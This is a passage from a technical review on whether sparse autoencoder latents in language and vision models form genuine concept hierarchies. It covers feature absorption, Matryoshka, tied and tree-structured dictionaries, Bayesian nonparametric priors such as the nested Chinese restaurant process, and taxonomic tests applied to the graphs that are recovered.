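Matryoshka's absorption rate in these results is about half that of C²R, although Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best design on absorption. C²R preserves predictions slightly better. All three remedies reduce absorption substantially compared with BatchTopK, but their effect on splitting is too small to be clear at this L0. With 26 letters, 1.10 latents per letter means two or three extra latents in total, and 1.04 means one.

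A low absorption rate doesn't guarantee a good dictionary either. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, but the similarity between latents rose to 0.57 and reconstruction got worse.

### Recovered or imposed

There is good evidence that recovered parents are real in the case of first letters. The probe finds the letter without an SAE, and the ablation shows that the model uses the S direction on "short". A remedy that makes the letter latent fire on such words again therefore restores something researchers already knew was there. Nested levels, penalties on overlap and (apparently) a higher L0 also all reduce absorption, in different ways. If the parent were an artifact of one method, the others would be less likely to find it.

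These methods can recover known parents, but they may also find parents that aren't real. This is a particular concern for Matryoshka training, which imposes an order in advance. The inner level is trained to reconstruct the input on its own, so it will contain relatively general or strong features even if nothing in the model is hierarchical.

In the earlier example of crossed colours and shapes, if the colour directions were stronger, an inner level of three latents would learn the colours and the outer level could add the shapes, although neither property is a parent of the other. A latent's position in a Matryoshka dictionary is therefore evidence of a parent-child relation only if the latents also fire in the right pattern, and more strongly than the weak firing that hedging could produce.

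Defenders of Matryoshka SAEs can reply that the loss does not specify which latent is the parent of which, or even that there are any parents. In the synthetic trees, the links between particular parents and children came from the data. Specific links are therefore more informative than the mere presence of general latents. This argument would be stronger if the same training produced few such links on data whose features were correlated but not nested.

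Tied SAEs are useful here because they don't impose an order on their latents. Their encoder and decoder vectors must be the same, and absorption needs them to differ, so a tied SAE cannot absorb in the usual way. In the simulations in *Broken Latents*, tied SAEs with spare latents recovered a parent and its two children exactly. In a small test with four independent features and no hierarchy, a tied SAE with eight latents learned the four features and left the other latents unused, while an ordinary SAE learned an extra latent for a combination of two features.

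These results did not carry over to a real model, Gemma 2 2B, where tied SAEs still showed what looked like absorption. A likely reason is that the model has more features than the dictionary has latents. Tied SAEs also mixed parent and child features in simulations with too few latents.

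## What do Bayesian nonparametric models infer about hierarchy?

Bayesian nonparametric models treat the tree as unknown and infer it from data, whereas the methods described so far extract a tree from a trained dictionary or build one into its design. Such a model starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible tree, and uses the data to update these probabilities, giving a posterior. "Nonparametric" means that the tree can grow as more data arrive, so researchers don't have to fix its size in advance, as they do with a dictionary's width.

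### The prior inside the training loss

An SAE has a prior too, although researchers rarely write it down. If the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the L1 loss is, up to scaling and a constant, the negative logarithm of a posterior probability:

$$-\log p(z \mid h) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert h - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\rVert_2^2 + \beta \sum_i z_i + \text{const}$$

The second term comes from a prior proportional to $\prod_i e^{-\beta z_i}$. This product has one factor per latent, so it treats the latents as independent, and whether the dog latent fires does not change the probability that the labrador latent fires. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) derives the priors of several SAE designs in this way. The prior for a TopK SAE makes every set of $k$ latents equally probable, so "dog" and "labrador" are no more likely to fire together than "dog" and "base64".

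The data can override the prior, and latents in trained SAEs often fire together. But the prior penalizes a parent for firing alongside its child more than it should. We can calculate the excess with a simplified prior that considers only which latents fire. Suppose again that 5 percent of inputs contain a labrador and 15 percent contain another dog. The penalty for a firing pattern is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats.

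| Dog latent | Prior on the two latents | Average cost per input (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on all dogs | Independent | 0.699 |
| Silent on labradors | Independent | 0.621 |
| Fires on all dogs | Labrador fires only with dog | 0.613 |
| Silent on labradors | Never fire together | 0.613 |

If the prior treats latents as independent, turning off the dog latent on labradors lowers the penalty, which again leads to absorption. If the prior allows the labrador latent to fire only with the dog latent, the dog latent can stay active at no extra penalty. But a prior under which the two never fire together describes the absorbed code equally well, so we can't tell from firing patterns alone which code is right.

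Topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of themes, connect these priors to models of hierarchy. In the best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a probability distribution over words. Each document mixes topics in its own proportions, and each word is drawn from one of those topics. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) applies this idea to embeddings. In its model, a document consists of many small vectors instead of words. Each vector points along its topic's direction with a random strength, and the embedding is the sum of these vectors plus noise. As the vectors become smaller and more numerous, the most probable topic strengths become those that minimise the L1 loss. Each latent is then a topic, and its activation is the weight of that topic in the document.

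The derivation is looser than the title suggests, because one step assumes that a parameter governing the total strength is large and the last step sets it to 1. The practical results are encouraging, though. Girrbach and Akata merged latents into 50 topics and asked a language model to pick out the intruder from six words, five of which came from the same topic. Averaged over five text collections, the language model succeeded 54 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for topics from the best of eight other topic models.

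Their model has no hierarchy. It assumes independent topics, and the merging step uses k-means clustering, which produces flat groups. They suggest hierarchical topic models as future work. But if latents are themes, a tree of latents need not be a taxonomy. For example, Muchane and colleagues found a divorce sub-latent under "marriage", although divorce is not a kind of marriage.

### From restaurant tables to trees

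The simplest model with an unlimited number of groups is the Chinese restaurant process (CRP). Customers enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables, one after another. The first sits at the first table. The $n$-th customer chooses according to

$$P(\text{occupied table } i) = \frac{n_i}{\alpha + n - 1}, \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n - 1}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of people already at table $i$ and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how often new tables open. Popular tables grow faster, but the probability of a seating plan does not depend on the order in which people arrive. Adding up the chances of a new table gives the expected number of tables:

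$$\mathbb{E}[K_n] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + i - 1}$$

For $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$ customers, the expected number of occupied tables is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 9.8$. For a million customers, it is only about 14.4.

In a Dirichlet process mixture, each table has its own distribution, such as a Gaussian with its own mean, and the customers at that table are data points drawn from it. Fitting the model means inferring the probable seating plans from the data, so the data help determine the number of clusters.

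*The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) extends this to trees. In the nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP), every table has a card with the name of another restaurant, and each restaurant appears on only one card. Each night a tourist chooses a table, and the next night goes to the restaurant named on its card, tracing a path down a tree of unlimited depth and breadth. With $\alpha = 1$, two tourists in the same restaurant choose the same table with probability 1/2, so their first three choices all agree with probability 1/8.

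To apply this to text, Blei and colleagues give each restaurant a topic. A document follows one path, and each of its words comes from a topic on that path. Words useful in every document collect at the root, and specialised words collect further down. A parent topic supplies the words its children have in common rather than summarising the children. The topics combine in a document much as a general "dog" direction and a breed's own direction add up in an activation. General topics therefore stay in use when specific ones are active, unlike an absorbed parent latent.

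The researchers tested the method on ten simulated collections of 100 documents each, and it recovered eight of the trees exactly. In one of the remaining two, it assigned a single path wrongly, and in the other it found a tree with a higher posterior probability than the true one. This was a favourable test because the documents were generated from the same model that the method fits, and their topics probably had little vocabulary in common.

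Given 536 abstracts from a computer science journal, the method put words such as "the" and "of" at the root and separated areas such as databases, algorithms and networking at the next level. The researchers had limited this tree to three levels and chosen its settings by hand, and it had 25 topics. When they removed the limit and inferred the settings from the same abstracts, the most probable number of topics was about 140. A nonparametric model does not require a fixed number of topics, but its other settings still strongly affect the size of the tree.

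Blei and colleagues also compared how well the tree and flat LDA predicted held-out abstracts. With around 140 topics, the tree did better. This is stronger evidence for a hierarchy than a readable tree, because the flat model could have predicted better. But they tested only one flat model, and they expect LDA to predict better than the tree on large collections if it can have enough topics, because it lets a document mix any of them.

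The restriction to one path would be a bigger problem for activations. A sentence about a dog in a Paris café needs one path for animals and another for cities. Blei and colleagues mention a variant in which a document can follow several paths, which would suit SAE codes better.

### Inputs that stop partway down

Some inputs, such as a text that mentions a dog but no breed, belong at a general level of a hierarchy. *Tree-Structured Stick Breaking Processes for Hierarchical Data* (Adams, Ghahramani and Jordan, 2010) uses a prior that can assign an input to any node of a tree. The prior represents the total probability as a stick of length 1. One piece goes to the root, the remainder is divided among the root's children, and the process repeats within each child's piece.

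If $N$ earlier inputs stopped at a node and $M$ passed through it to lower nodes, a new input that reaches the node stops there with probability

$$\frac{N + 1}{N + M + \alpha + 1}$$

Suppose that 15 inputs have stopped at "dog" and five have gone on to "labrador". With $\alpha = 1$, the next dog input stops at "dog" with probability $16/22$, or about 0.73. Otherwise it moves to a child node, which is selected in the same way as a table in the Chinese restaurant process. Each child's parameters are a noisy version of its parent's, so specific nodes inherit general properties.

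In one experiment, Adams and colleagues fitted a nonparametric tree to 50,000 small images, each described by 256 binary features from a deep network trained for image retrieval. Such trees have rarely been fitted to anything like activations. The higher levels of the tree captured broad differences in colour, and lower branches varied in texture and shape. The images had category labels, but the researchers did not use them in the clustering and evaluated this tree only by eye, so it is hard to tell whether the tree reflects any taxonomy of objects.

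This is also a tree of inputs, whereas in the nCRP the topics form a hierarchy. Feature splitting concerns latents, which are closer to topics, so a tree of images provides little evidence about whether one latent is the parent of another.

### Several features per input

An SAE usually represents a token with dozens of active latents, so it doesn't assign the token to a single cluster or path. The Indian buffet process (IBP) is a prior for such codes. Customers pass along an endless buffet, and each can take any number of dishes. The $i$-th customer takes a dish with probability $m/i$ if $m$ earlier customers have taken it, then tries a random number of new dishes, averaging $\alpha/i$.

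Each customer takes $\alpha$ dishes on average, so $\alpha$ corresponds to L0. The number of dishes in use corresponds to the number of live latents, and after $n$ customers it is $\alpha(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$ on average. For $\alpha = 50$ and 10,000 inputs, that is about 489. The IBP infers the number of features from the data, but it generates each feature independently of the others, so, like the L1 penalty, it includes no parent-child relations between features.

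*The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (Miller, Griffiths and Jordan, 2012) adds a tree to the Indian buffet process that relates the inputs to one another. Each feature is off at the root and can switch on along any branch, after which every input below that point has it. Suppose a feature occurs in 19 percent of inputs. Two inputs whose paths separate at the root both have it with probability 0.036. If they share the first half of their paths, the probability is 0.109, about three times as high.

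Here too the tree connects inputs, and researchers have to supply it in advance, so the model cannot discover a hierarchy of features. It might still help test whether latents follow a known taxonomy of words. Researchers could use the taxonomy as the tree and compare the model's predictions of which latents fire on which words with those of the ordinary IBP, the special case in which all branches meet at the root. Much better predictions would show that the latents follow the taxonomy, but not that any latent is the parent of another.

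### Trees against chains and rings

The nCRP and the stick-breaking model produce a tree whatever the data are like, so testing whether a tree is the right form requires comparing it with alternatives. *The Discovery of Structural Form* (Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2008) compares flat clusters, chains, rings, trees and grids, among other forms. For each form, the method searches for the graph over which the objects' properties vary most smoothly, with a penalty for complexity. The form whose best graph scored highest was a tree for animals, a ring for colours and a chain for US Supreme Court judges, based on their votes.

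The same comparison could help with several cases described earlier. It should favour a ring for weekdays, a chain for character counts, and something like a grid for crossed properties such as colour and shape, where each object has a position along two separate dimensions.

But the result only shows which form on the list fits best. A taxonomy of countries with continuous positions inside each country would match none of the simple forms exactly. The comparison also needs enough data. When Kemp and Tenenbaum gave their method only five properties of each animal, it selected flat clusters. It found the tree only with many more properties.

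### A Bayes factor for one parent and one child

Suppose a parent latent fires on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and a child latent fires on 40 of those 100 and nowhere else. One hypothesis is a gated model, in which the child can fire only when the parent does, and then does so with unknown probability $q$. The alternative is that the child fires with probability $q$ on any input, whether or not the parent fires. Under both hypotheses, the prior on $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

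The model of the parent is the same in both cases and cancels. The Bayes factor is therefore

$$K = \frac{\int_0^1 q^{40}(1-q)^{60}\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^{40}(1-q)^{960}\,dq} = \frac{1001\binom{1000}{40}}{101\binom{100}{40}} \approx e^{102.7}$$

The gated model wins by about 103 nats, a factor of more than $10^{44}$.

Suppose absorption stops the parent from firing on the 40 inputs where the child fires. The parent then fires only on the other 60, so the two never fire together. The true features still form the same hierarchy, but the gated model assigns this pattern zero probability. The table shows how much better each model fits than independence, in nats, before and after absorption. A negative number means that independence fits better.

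| Model of the child | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only with the parent | 102.7 | impossible |
| As above, but also fires on 1% of inputs without the parent | 93.7 | −25.3 |
| Separate unknown rates with and without the parent | 95.9 | −1.5 |
| Never fires with the parent | impossible | 2.6 |

With absorption, even a hierarchical model that allows a 1 percent exception rate still scores 25 nats below the independent model. The evidence that the latents exclude each other is also weak, at 2.6 nats, because independent latents with these frequencies would overlap on only two or three inputs.

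So the method has to use something other than absorbed latents. A linear probe for "dog" that works on labradors would fire on all 100 dog inputs and restore the original result, much as Chanin and colleagues' probe still found the S in "short". But someone has to name the concept before training a probe, so probes can test a proposed hierarchy but not discover an unexpected one. The method could also model the activations directly, since they still contain the full dog direction on labrador inputs.

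Even without absorption, most of the 103 nats are evidence that the latents are related in some way. The model with two separate rates also beats independence by 95.9 nats, which leaves only 6.8 nats of evidence for strict implication over a looser relation. This is still a factor of about 900, but a "red triangle" latent under "red" would pass the same test, as would any latent nested under a very broad one.

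The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, which neighbouring tokens are not. In the language models that Lubana and colleagues studied, the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80 percent of the variance in an activation. If the 1,000 inputs were 100 passages of ten tokens each, and the latents fired on whole passages, the gated model's lead would drop from 103 nats to about 12.

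### Clusters that aren't there

Nonparametric models can also split one true cluster into several. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) fit a Dirichlet process mixture with a fixed $\alpha$ to data from a single Gaussian cluster. They prove that the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to 0 as the data accumulate, even though the mixture's components have exactly the right shape and variance.

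A seating plan that puts one data point at its own table has a prior probability about $1/n$ times that of the plan with everyone together. But there are $n$ points that could sit alone, so the combined probability of these plans stays comparable to that of the single-table plan however large $n$ becomes. This already keeps the probability of one cluster from approaching 1. Plans that separate two points, three points and so on add further terms that shrink like $\tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$, and the sum of such terms grows without bound. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), by the same researchers, extends the basic result, that the model does not settle on the true number of components, to a broad class of mixtures, including multivariate Gaussians.

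The extra clusters tend to be very small. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, proves that if the data come from $K$ components of the shape the model assumes, the number of clusters grows roughly like $\log n$ with the number of data points $n$, but the share of data outside the $K$ largest clusters goes to zero. The total weight of the superfluous components shrinks at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 times as much data reduces it about tenfold. The large clusters may therefore be meaningful even when the total number of clusters is misleading.

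Inferring $\alpha$ from the data also helps. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that with a suitable prior on $\alpha$, such as a uniform distribution between zero and some maximum, the model can find the right number of clusters. As the data accumulate, the inferred $\alpha$ approaches zero, which makes new clusters increasingly improbable. The main proof covers non-overlapping components confined to bounded regions. With a fixed $\alpha$, the model fails to find the right number even in this easy case.

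Overlap is hard to avoid in activations, so the guarantee may not apply to them. Blei and colleagues put a prior on this parameter when they compared their trees with LDA, but they fixed it for the trees they displayed. An nCRP runs a Chinese restaurant process at every node, so overcounting could in principle add false children throughout the tree, although the proofs concern flat mixtures.

Another remedy is to put a prior on the number of components. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) notes that this leads to the correct number for many common models, including Gaussian mixtures. But the components must have exactly the right shape. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of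 components goes to zero. They conjecture the same for Dirichlet process mixtures.

This happens because a mixture can often combine several components to approximate a shape that no single component can match. Two overlapping Gaussians, for example, might approximate a slightly skewed cluster. More data reveals smaller errors in the approximation, and the model adds components to correct them. If the prior sets a maximum number of components, the posterior usually ends up at that maximum. In two sets of gene-expression data, Cai and colleagues found that the inferred number of components looked precise at each sample size but rose as they added data.

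This resembles how a wider dictionary cuts a continuous feature into shorter arcs. A Gaussian mixture fitted to activations on a circle would also need more and more pieces to follow the curve, though the amount of data would limit their number, rather than the dictionary's width. A tree that keeps gaining branches with more data is therefore weak evidence of hierarchy unless the components are known to have the right shape. Branches that stay the same as the sample grows are more informative.

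Researchers could also run a null control by fitting the same tree model to simulated activations with the same overall spread but no hierarchy, and counting the branches it finds. The simulated clusters should be realistically non-Gaussian, because perfectly Gaussian clusters would not reproduce the problem that Cai and colleagues describe.

### Structured priors for SAEs

No published work appears to apply the nCRP to SAE latents or language-model activations. *Nested Dictionary Learning for Hierarchical Organization of Imagery and Text* (2012) applies a similar method, but to images and text. It learns a dictionary together with the same type of tree as the nCRP uses, and infers both the depth and the width of the tree.

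Recent SAE research has replaced the independent prior in other ways. The usual prior treats both successive tokens and the latents on each token as independent. Temporal Feature Analysis, a method from Lubana and colleagues, splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part orthogonal to it, and assumes independence over time only for the new part. When they clustered the tokens of short stories by the predictable part, the clusters followed the events of the story. This hierarchy of passages may help in understanding a text, but it does not show which concepts contain which.

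Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, do something similar for images. A vision model divides an image into small patches, and the usual SAE loss stays the same if someone shuffles them, so it gives no reason to represent neighbouring patches of grass by the same latent. Their Spatial-SAE represents each patch by the sum of two codes. One should resemble the codes of neighbouring patches, and the other should capture local detail. The new loss adds the term

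$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert_2^2$$

where $s_i$ is the smooth code of patch $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between two neighbouring patches, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the term. A further term encourages contrast in the local code.

On synthetic data, Spatial-SAEs recovered the true concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. Some advantage was likely because the data had the smooth and local parts that the method assumes. On DINOv2, a real vision model, Spatial-SAE latents covered whole regions more consistently, but reconstruction was somewhat worse. This suggests that the independent prior causes some of the fragmentation in ordinary dictionaries. However, the fragments here are parts of an image region, and the new prior links neighbouring patches rather than parent and child latents.

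The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues links parents to children with a gate, which in Bayesian terms is a prior that gives zero probability to a child being active without its parent. But the number of sub-latents and the depth of the tree are fixed, and training produces one dictionary without measuring how much more probable its tree is than a flat alternative. A Bayesian version could combine Girrbach and Akata's model of embeddings with several nCRP paths per input, so that each path adds a general direction and more specific ones.

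Computing time is one obstacle to such a model. Adams and colleagues ran 4,000 updates of their tree for 50,000 images. Each update took about three minutes on a single processor core, for a total of more than eight days. At that speed, one update on the billion activations that Muchane and colleagues used would take about six weeks. Modern hardware and approximate inference would shorten this considerably, and a first test could use a much smaller sample from a few known taxonomies.

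## Do recovered trees pass taxonomic tests?

Unless a dictionary's design assigns parents to latents, as the H-SAE's does, training produces only a list of latents. Researchers then have to work out which latents are children of which others before they can check whether the resulting tree behaves like a taxonomy.

### From firing patterns to a graph

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Their inputs were patches, the small squares into which CLIP divides an image. For each pair of latents they computed

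$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\ i \text{ and } j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\ j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}$$

where $A_{jp}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on patch $p$. This is the share of latent $j$'s total activation that falls on patches where latent $i$ is also active. If it is at least 0.75, latent $i$ becomes a parent of latent $j$.

Suppose a labrador latent fires on four patches, with activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a dog latent fires on the first three. Those three patches account for 9 of the labrador latent's 10 units of activation, so the score is 0.9, although the dog latent is active on only three quarters of the labrador patches. The measure is also directional. If the dog latent fires on many other dogs too, only a small share of its activation falls on labrador patches, so the labrador latent does not count as the dog latent's parent. However, two near-duplicate latents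 could each count as the other's parent.

Using patches instead of whole images matters because cows often stand in fields, so "cow" could otherwise end up under "field". Wittenmayer and colleagues chose the threshold by eye, as the lowest value at which they saw no spurious children. The links usually form a directed acyclic graph, which has no loops but in which a latent can have several parents.

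Human annotators rated most linked pairs as mostly or fully related, but two concepts can be related without one including the other. The researchers therefore showed 1,000 linked pairs to GPT-5.5, which judged both concepts coherent in 727 of them and identified a clear parent and child in 376. The graph had the same direction in 300 of those 376 pairs, or 80 percent. That is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the 300 matches are only 30 percent of the links tested. The prompt counted parts as children, so "tail" could pass as a child of "dog".

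### What a good hierarchy requires

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien and colleagues propose a broader set of tests. They require each latent to be interpretable and list six other requirements.

| Requirement | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical abstractness | The child is more specific than the parent |
| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent resemble one another |
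| Activation implication | The parent is active whenever the child is |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, the parent is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | An active parent often has an active child |
| Conditional correlation | When a child is active, the parent's activation tends to rise with that of its strongest child |

To score abstractness without human labels, they measure how similar the inputs that activate a latent are to one another:

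$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{x,y} \tilde a_f(x)\,\tilde a_f(y)\,\cos\big(e(x), e(y)\big)}{\sum_{x,y} \tilde a_f(x)\,\tilde a_f(y)}$$

Here $\tilde a_f(x)$ is the latent's activation on image $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $e(x)$ is the image's embedding. A pair passes if the child's score is higher than the parent's. The formulas for dominance and refinement are simpler:

$$s_{ad}(p,c) = P\big(a_p \ge a_c \mid p \text{ and } c \text{ active}\big), \qquad s_{rf}(p) = P\big(\text{some child of } p \text{ active} \mid p \text{ active}\big)$$

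The abstractness and sibling similarity tests catch different mistakes. If a dictionary split "dog" into two random halves, each half would be as varied as the whole, so the parent-child pairs would pass the abstractness test only about half the time. But a meaningless parent that fired on both whales and typewriters would pass easily, because it would be more varied than either child. The sibling similarity test would catch that parent, but it would give a perfect score to two copies of the same latent.

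Grandien and colleagues tried the measures on the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The child was the more specific category in 94 percent of pairs, and the average similarity between siblings was 0.86. A real taxonomy therefore scores well, but a scrambled tree of the same classes might also score well on abstractness, so it would be a useful comparison.

### Results on three image encoders

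Grandien and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 (a vision model trained without text) and Gemma-4 E2B (a language model that also accepts images). Almost all the dictionaries had 6,144 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. They built the graphs with the formula from *CFM* and a stricter threshold of 0.9. They discarded very rare latents, small isolated groups and any latent whose children made up at least 5 percent of the dictionary. They also removed links that skipped a level.

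The table shows the CLIP graphs, averaged over three training runs. One Matryoshka design nests dictionaries of increasing width. The other reconstructs each input with its 64 strongest latents, then with its 128 strongest, and so on. The last column is calculated from the reported numbers of links and latents.

| Dictionary | Latents in the graph | Latents below the second level | Parents per child |
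|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 2.1 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the graphs have two levels. Only the H-SAE's is a forest, because its design allows each child just one parent. In the others, many children have two or more parents, even after links that skip a level are removed.

The plain TopK SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, although nothing in its training refers to parents and children. This gives some support to the view that splitting reveals a hierarchy, since a hierarchical loss cannot have produced the sensible groups. But the graph covers only about a third of the latents, and TopK scored poorly on dominance, refinement and conditional correlation. Absorption could explain part of this. If a dog latent does not fire on most labradors, the threshold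 removes its link to the labrador latent, which then no longer counts as a child. The high rate of activation implication among the remaining pairs therefore follows from how the graph was constructed.

The nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE has the deepest graph, but its lower levels may contain many near-copies. For about 1,700 of its latents on CLIP, more than half of the inputs that activate either the latent or its closest sibling activate both. These latents look more like duplicates or overlapping pieces of a continuous feature than alternative subtypes.

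The H-SAE scored close to zero on abstractness, where chance is 0.5. Its parent features were somewhat coherent, but many of its child features had no recognisable theme. One parent responds to scenes of the environment and pollution, but its children have no clear connection to these scenes. The H-SAE therefore met the firing requirements that its gate enforces, but did not produce a meaningful hierarchy.

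The settings may partly explain this. With 32 of 361 parents active on every image, the average parent fires on about 9 percent of images, compared with about 0.2 percent of the time in the 16,000-parent version that Muchane and colleagues trained on text. Parents this broad may have made it hard for the 16 sub-latents under each one to represent coherent subtypes.

All the designs also showed what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which a child latent lowers its parent's activation without bringing it to zero. For example, in the $\delta$ family from the earlier account of absorption, suppose the labrador feature has strength $s$, so that the activation is $f_1 + s f_2$. The labrador latent then fires at $s$ and the dog latent at $1 - \delta s$. With $\delta = 0.4$, raising $s$ from 0.5 to 2 lowers the dog latent's activation from 0.8 to 0.2. Activation implication holds throughout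 this range and the reconstruction is exact, yet the two activations move in opposite directions. Conditional correlations were positive on average, but negative for many parents in every design.

Low dominance is harder to interpret. Grandien and colleagues treat an activation as the strength of the evidence for a concept, but it also measures how far the model's activation extends in a certain direction. A model could represent "labrador" more strongly than "dog" while still representing labradors as a kind of dog.

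The matching-pursuit SAE, which recovered a synthetic tree in an earlier test, produced an empty graph on CLIP. Its step-by-step encoding makes similar latents less likely to fire together, and the extraction method links only latents that do. Linking latents by the similarity of their activations instead produced a graph of about 500 latents, but the child was more specific than its parent in only about 3 percent of pairs. Every graph except the H-SAE's depends on this kind of extraction, which uses only one of the six requirements.

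The main patterns were similar across the three encoders. But all the inputs were images, even for Gemma-4, so the results may not carry over to dictionaries trained on text.

### False parents in a language model

Activation implication alone is a poor guide to hierarchy. In *Tree SAE*, Cao and colleagues describe a latent in GPT-2 small that fires on about 20 percent of tokens and has no clear meaning. Many other latents fire only when it does, so it looks like a perfect parent for unrelated concepts.

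A false parent does not have to fire everywhere. Another latent responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fires weakly on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those political words passes as its child. Hedging could create this kind of false parent, though Cao and colleagues did not test whether it caused this one.

They add a reconstruction condition, which requires both latents to point towards the child's concept:

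$$S(p,c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

Here $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder vectors of the parent and child latents, and $d_c^*$ is the direction of a linear probe trained to predict when the child latent fires. If the probe direction for "labrador" is $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$, and the latents for dog and labrador point along $f_1$ and $f_2$, the score is 0.71. For the political latent, the time latent contributes little along the probe direction, so the score is low.

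The probe itself could make a genuine parent fail, because it can recognise labradors from $f_2$ alone and may not use what they share with other dogs. Reconstruction alone is also not enough, because a latent for fragments such as "Mon" and "Poly" matches the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent does. A "red triangle" latent can satisfy both conditions under "red", so passing them does not rule out crossed properties such as colour and shape.

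In the Tree SAE, a child can fire only when its parent does. The loss also requires the upper levels to reconstruct the input without the lower ones, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method moves inactive children to parents with large accumulated errors. The tree's shape therefore depends on where the dictionary needs more capacity as well as on what the concepts mean.

To compare designs, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and trained a probe for each child. A parent-child pair passed if both latents were among the five, out of 24,576, that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs had many more passing pairs than TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs, and children of the same parent fired together less than 3 percent of the time. But the Tree SAE loss encourages the property that the test measures, so the result mainly shows that the training worked,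 though some of the tree's pairs still failed.

Cao and colleagues also found that the decoder vectors of parents and children were almost at right angles. Among pairs with perfect activation implication, the average absolute cosine similarity was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Some of those pairs may be false, but a true child's vector can also differ from its parent's if the child represents only what the parent leaves out. Wittenmayer and colleagues ran into this problem when they named latents by their closest word in CLIP. The vector of a latent for baked potatoes matched "Inspiron", a laptop brand. Adding the vector of its parent, "potatoes", gave a sensible name.

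### Latents with several parents

A tree allows each latent at most one parent, even when two fit well. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that this distorts the resulting hierarchy. Their method, AG-SAE, lets each latent have no parent, one or several. It compares whole sets of possible parents and uses the graph it finds to guide further training.

For a set of latents to count as a child's parents, they must all be active on most of the child's inputs, their combined contribution must resemble the child's, and the child must improve on their reconstruction. Under the last condition, a "red triangle" latent is not a child of "red" or "triangle" if those two are both active and already reconstruct the input, because it adds nothing to the reconstruction.

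The resemblance condition is more questionable. With $z_c d_c$ as the child's contribution and $P$ as the set of parents, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p \big\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c d_c \rVert^2}$$

where both averages are over inputs on which the child is active. Suppose that on a labrador input the dog latent supplies $f_1$ and the labrador latent supplies only $f_2$. This is a clean division of labour, but the score is $1 - 2 = -1$. The rule therefore favours children that repeat some of their parents' content, whereas the pairs that Cao and colleagues measured mostly did not.

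AG-SAE recovered every parent set exactly in a toy model, and on real language-model activations its graphs scored better than those from tree-shaped SAEs or from methods that add links after training. The language model could still have a hierarchy, since a concept such as "guide dog" can have two parents even in a genuine hierarchy.

### Scores for tree-likeness

The cophenetic correlation, which comes from older research on clustering, measures how well a tree fits a set of distances. Hierarchical clustering builds a tree by repeatedly merging the closest groups. The cophenetic distance between two items is the height at which they first join the same group. The cophenetic correlation is the correlation between these heights and the original distances, and it equals 1 when the fit is perfect.

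Dasgupta's cost, which Sanjoy Dasgupta introduced in 2016, starts from similarities $w_{ij}$ instead:

$$\mathrm{cost}(T) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, n_{ij}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of items in the smallest branch that contains both $i$ and $j$. A tree has a low cost if similar items join in small branches.

The four-point condition tests the distances without building a tree. For any four items $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, it compares three sums:

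$$d_{ab}+d_{cd}, \qquad d_{ac}+d_{bd}, \qquad d_{ad}+d_{bc}$$

The distances fit a tree exactly if, for every set of four items, the two largest sums are equal.

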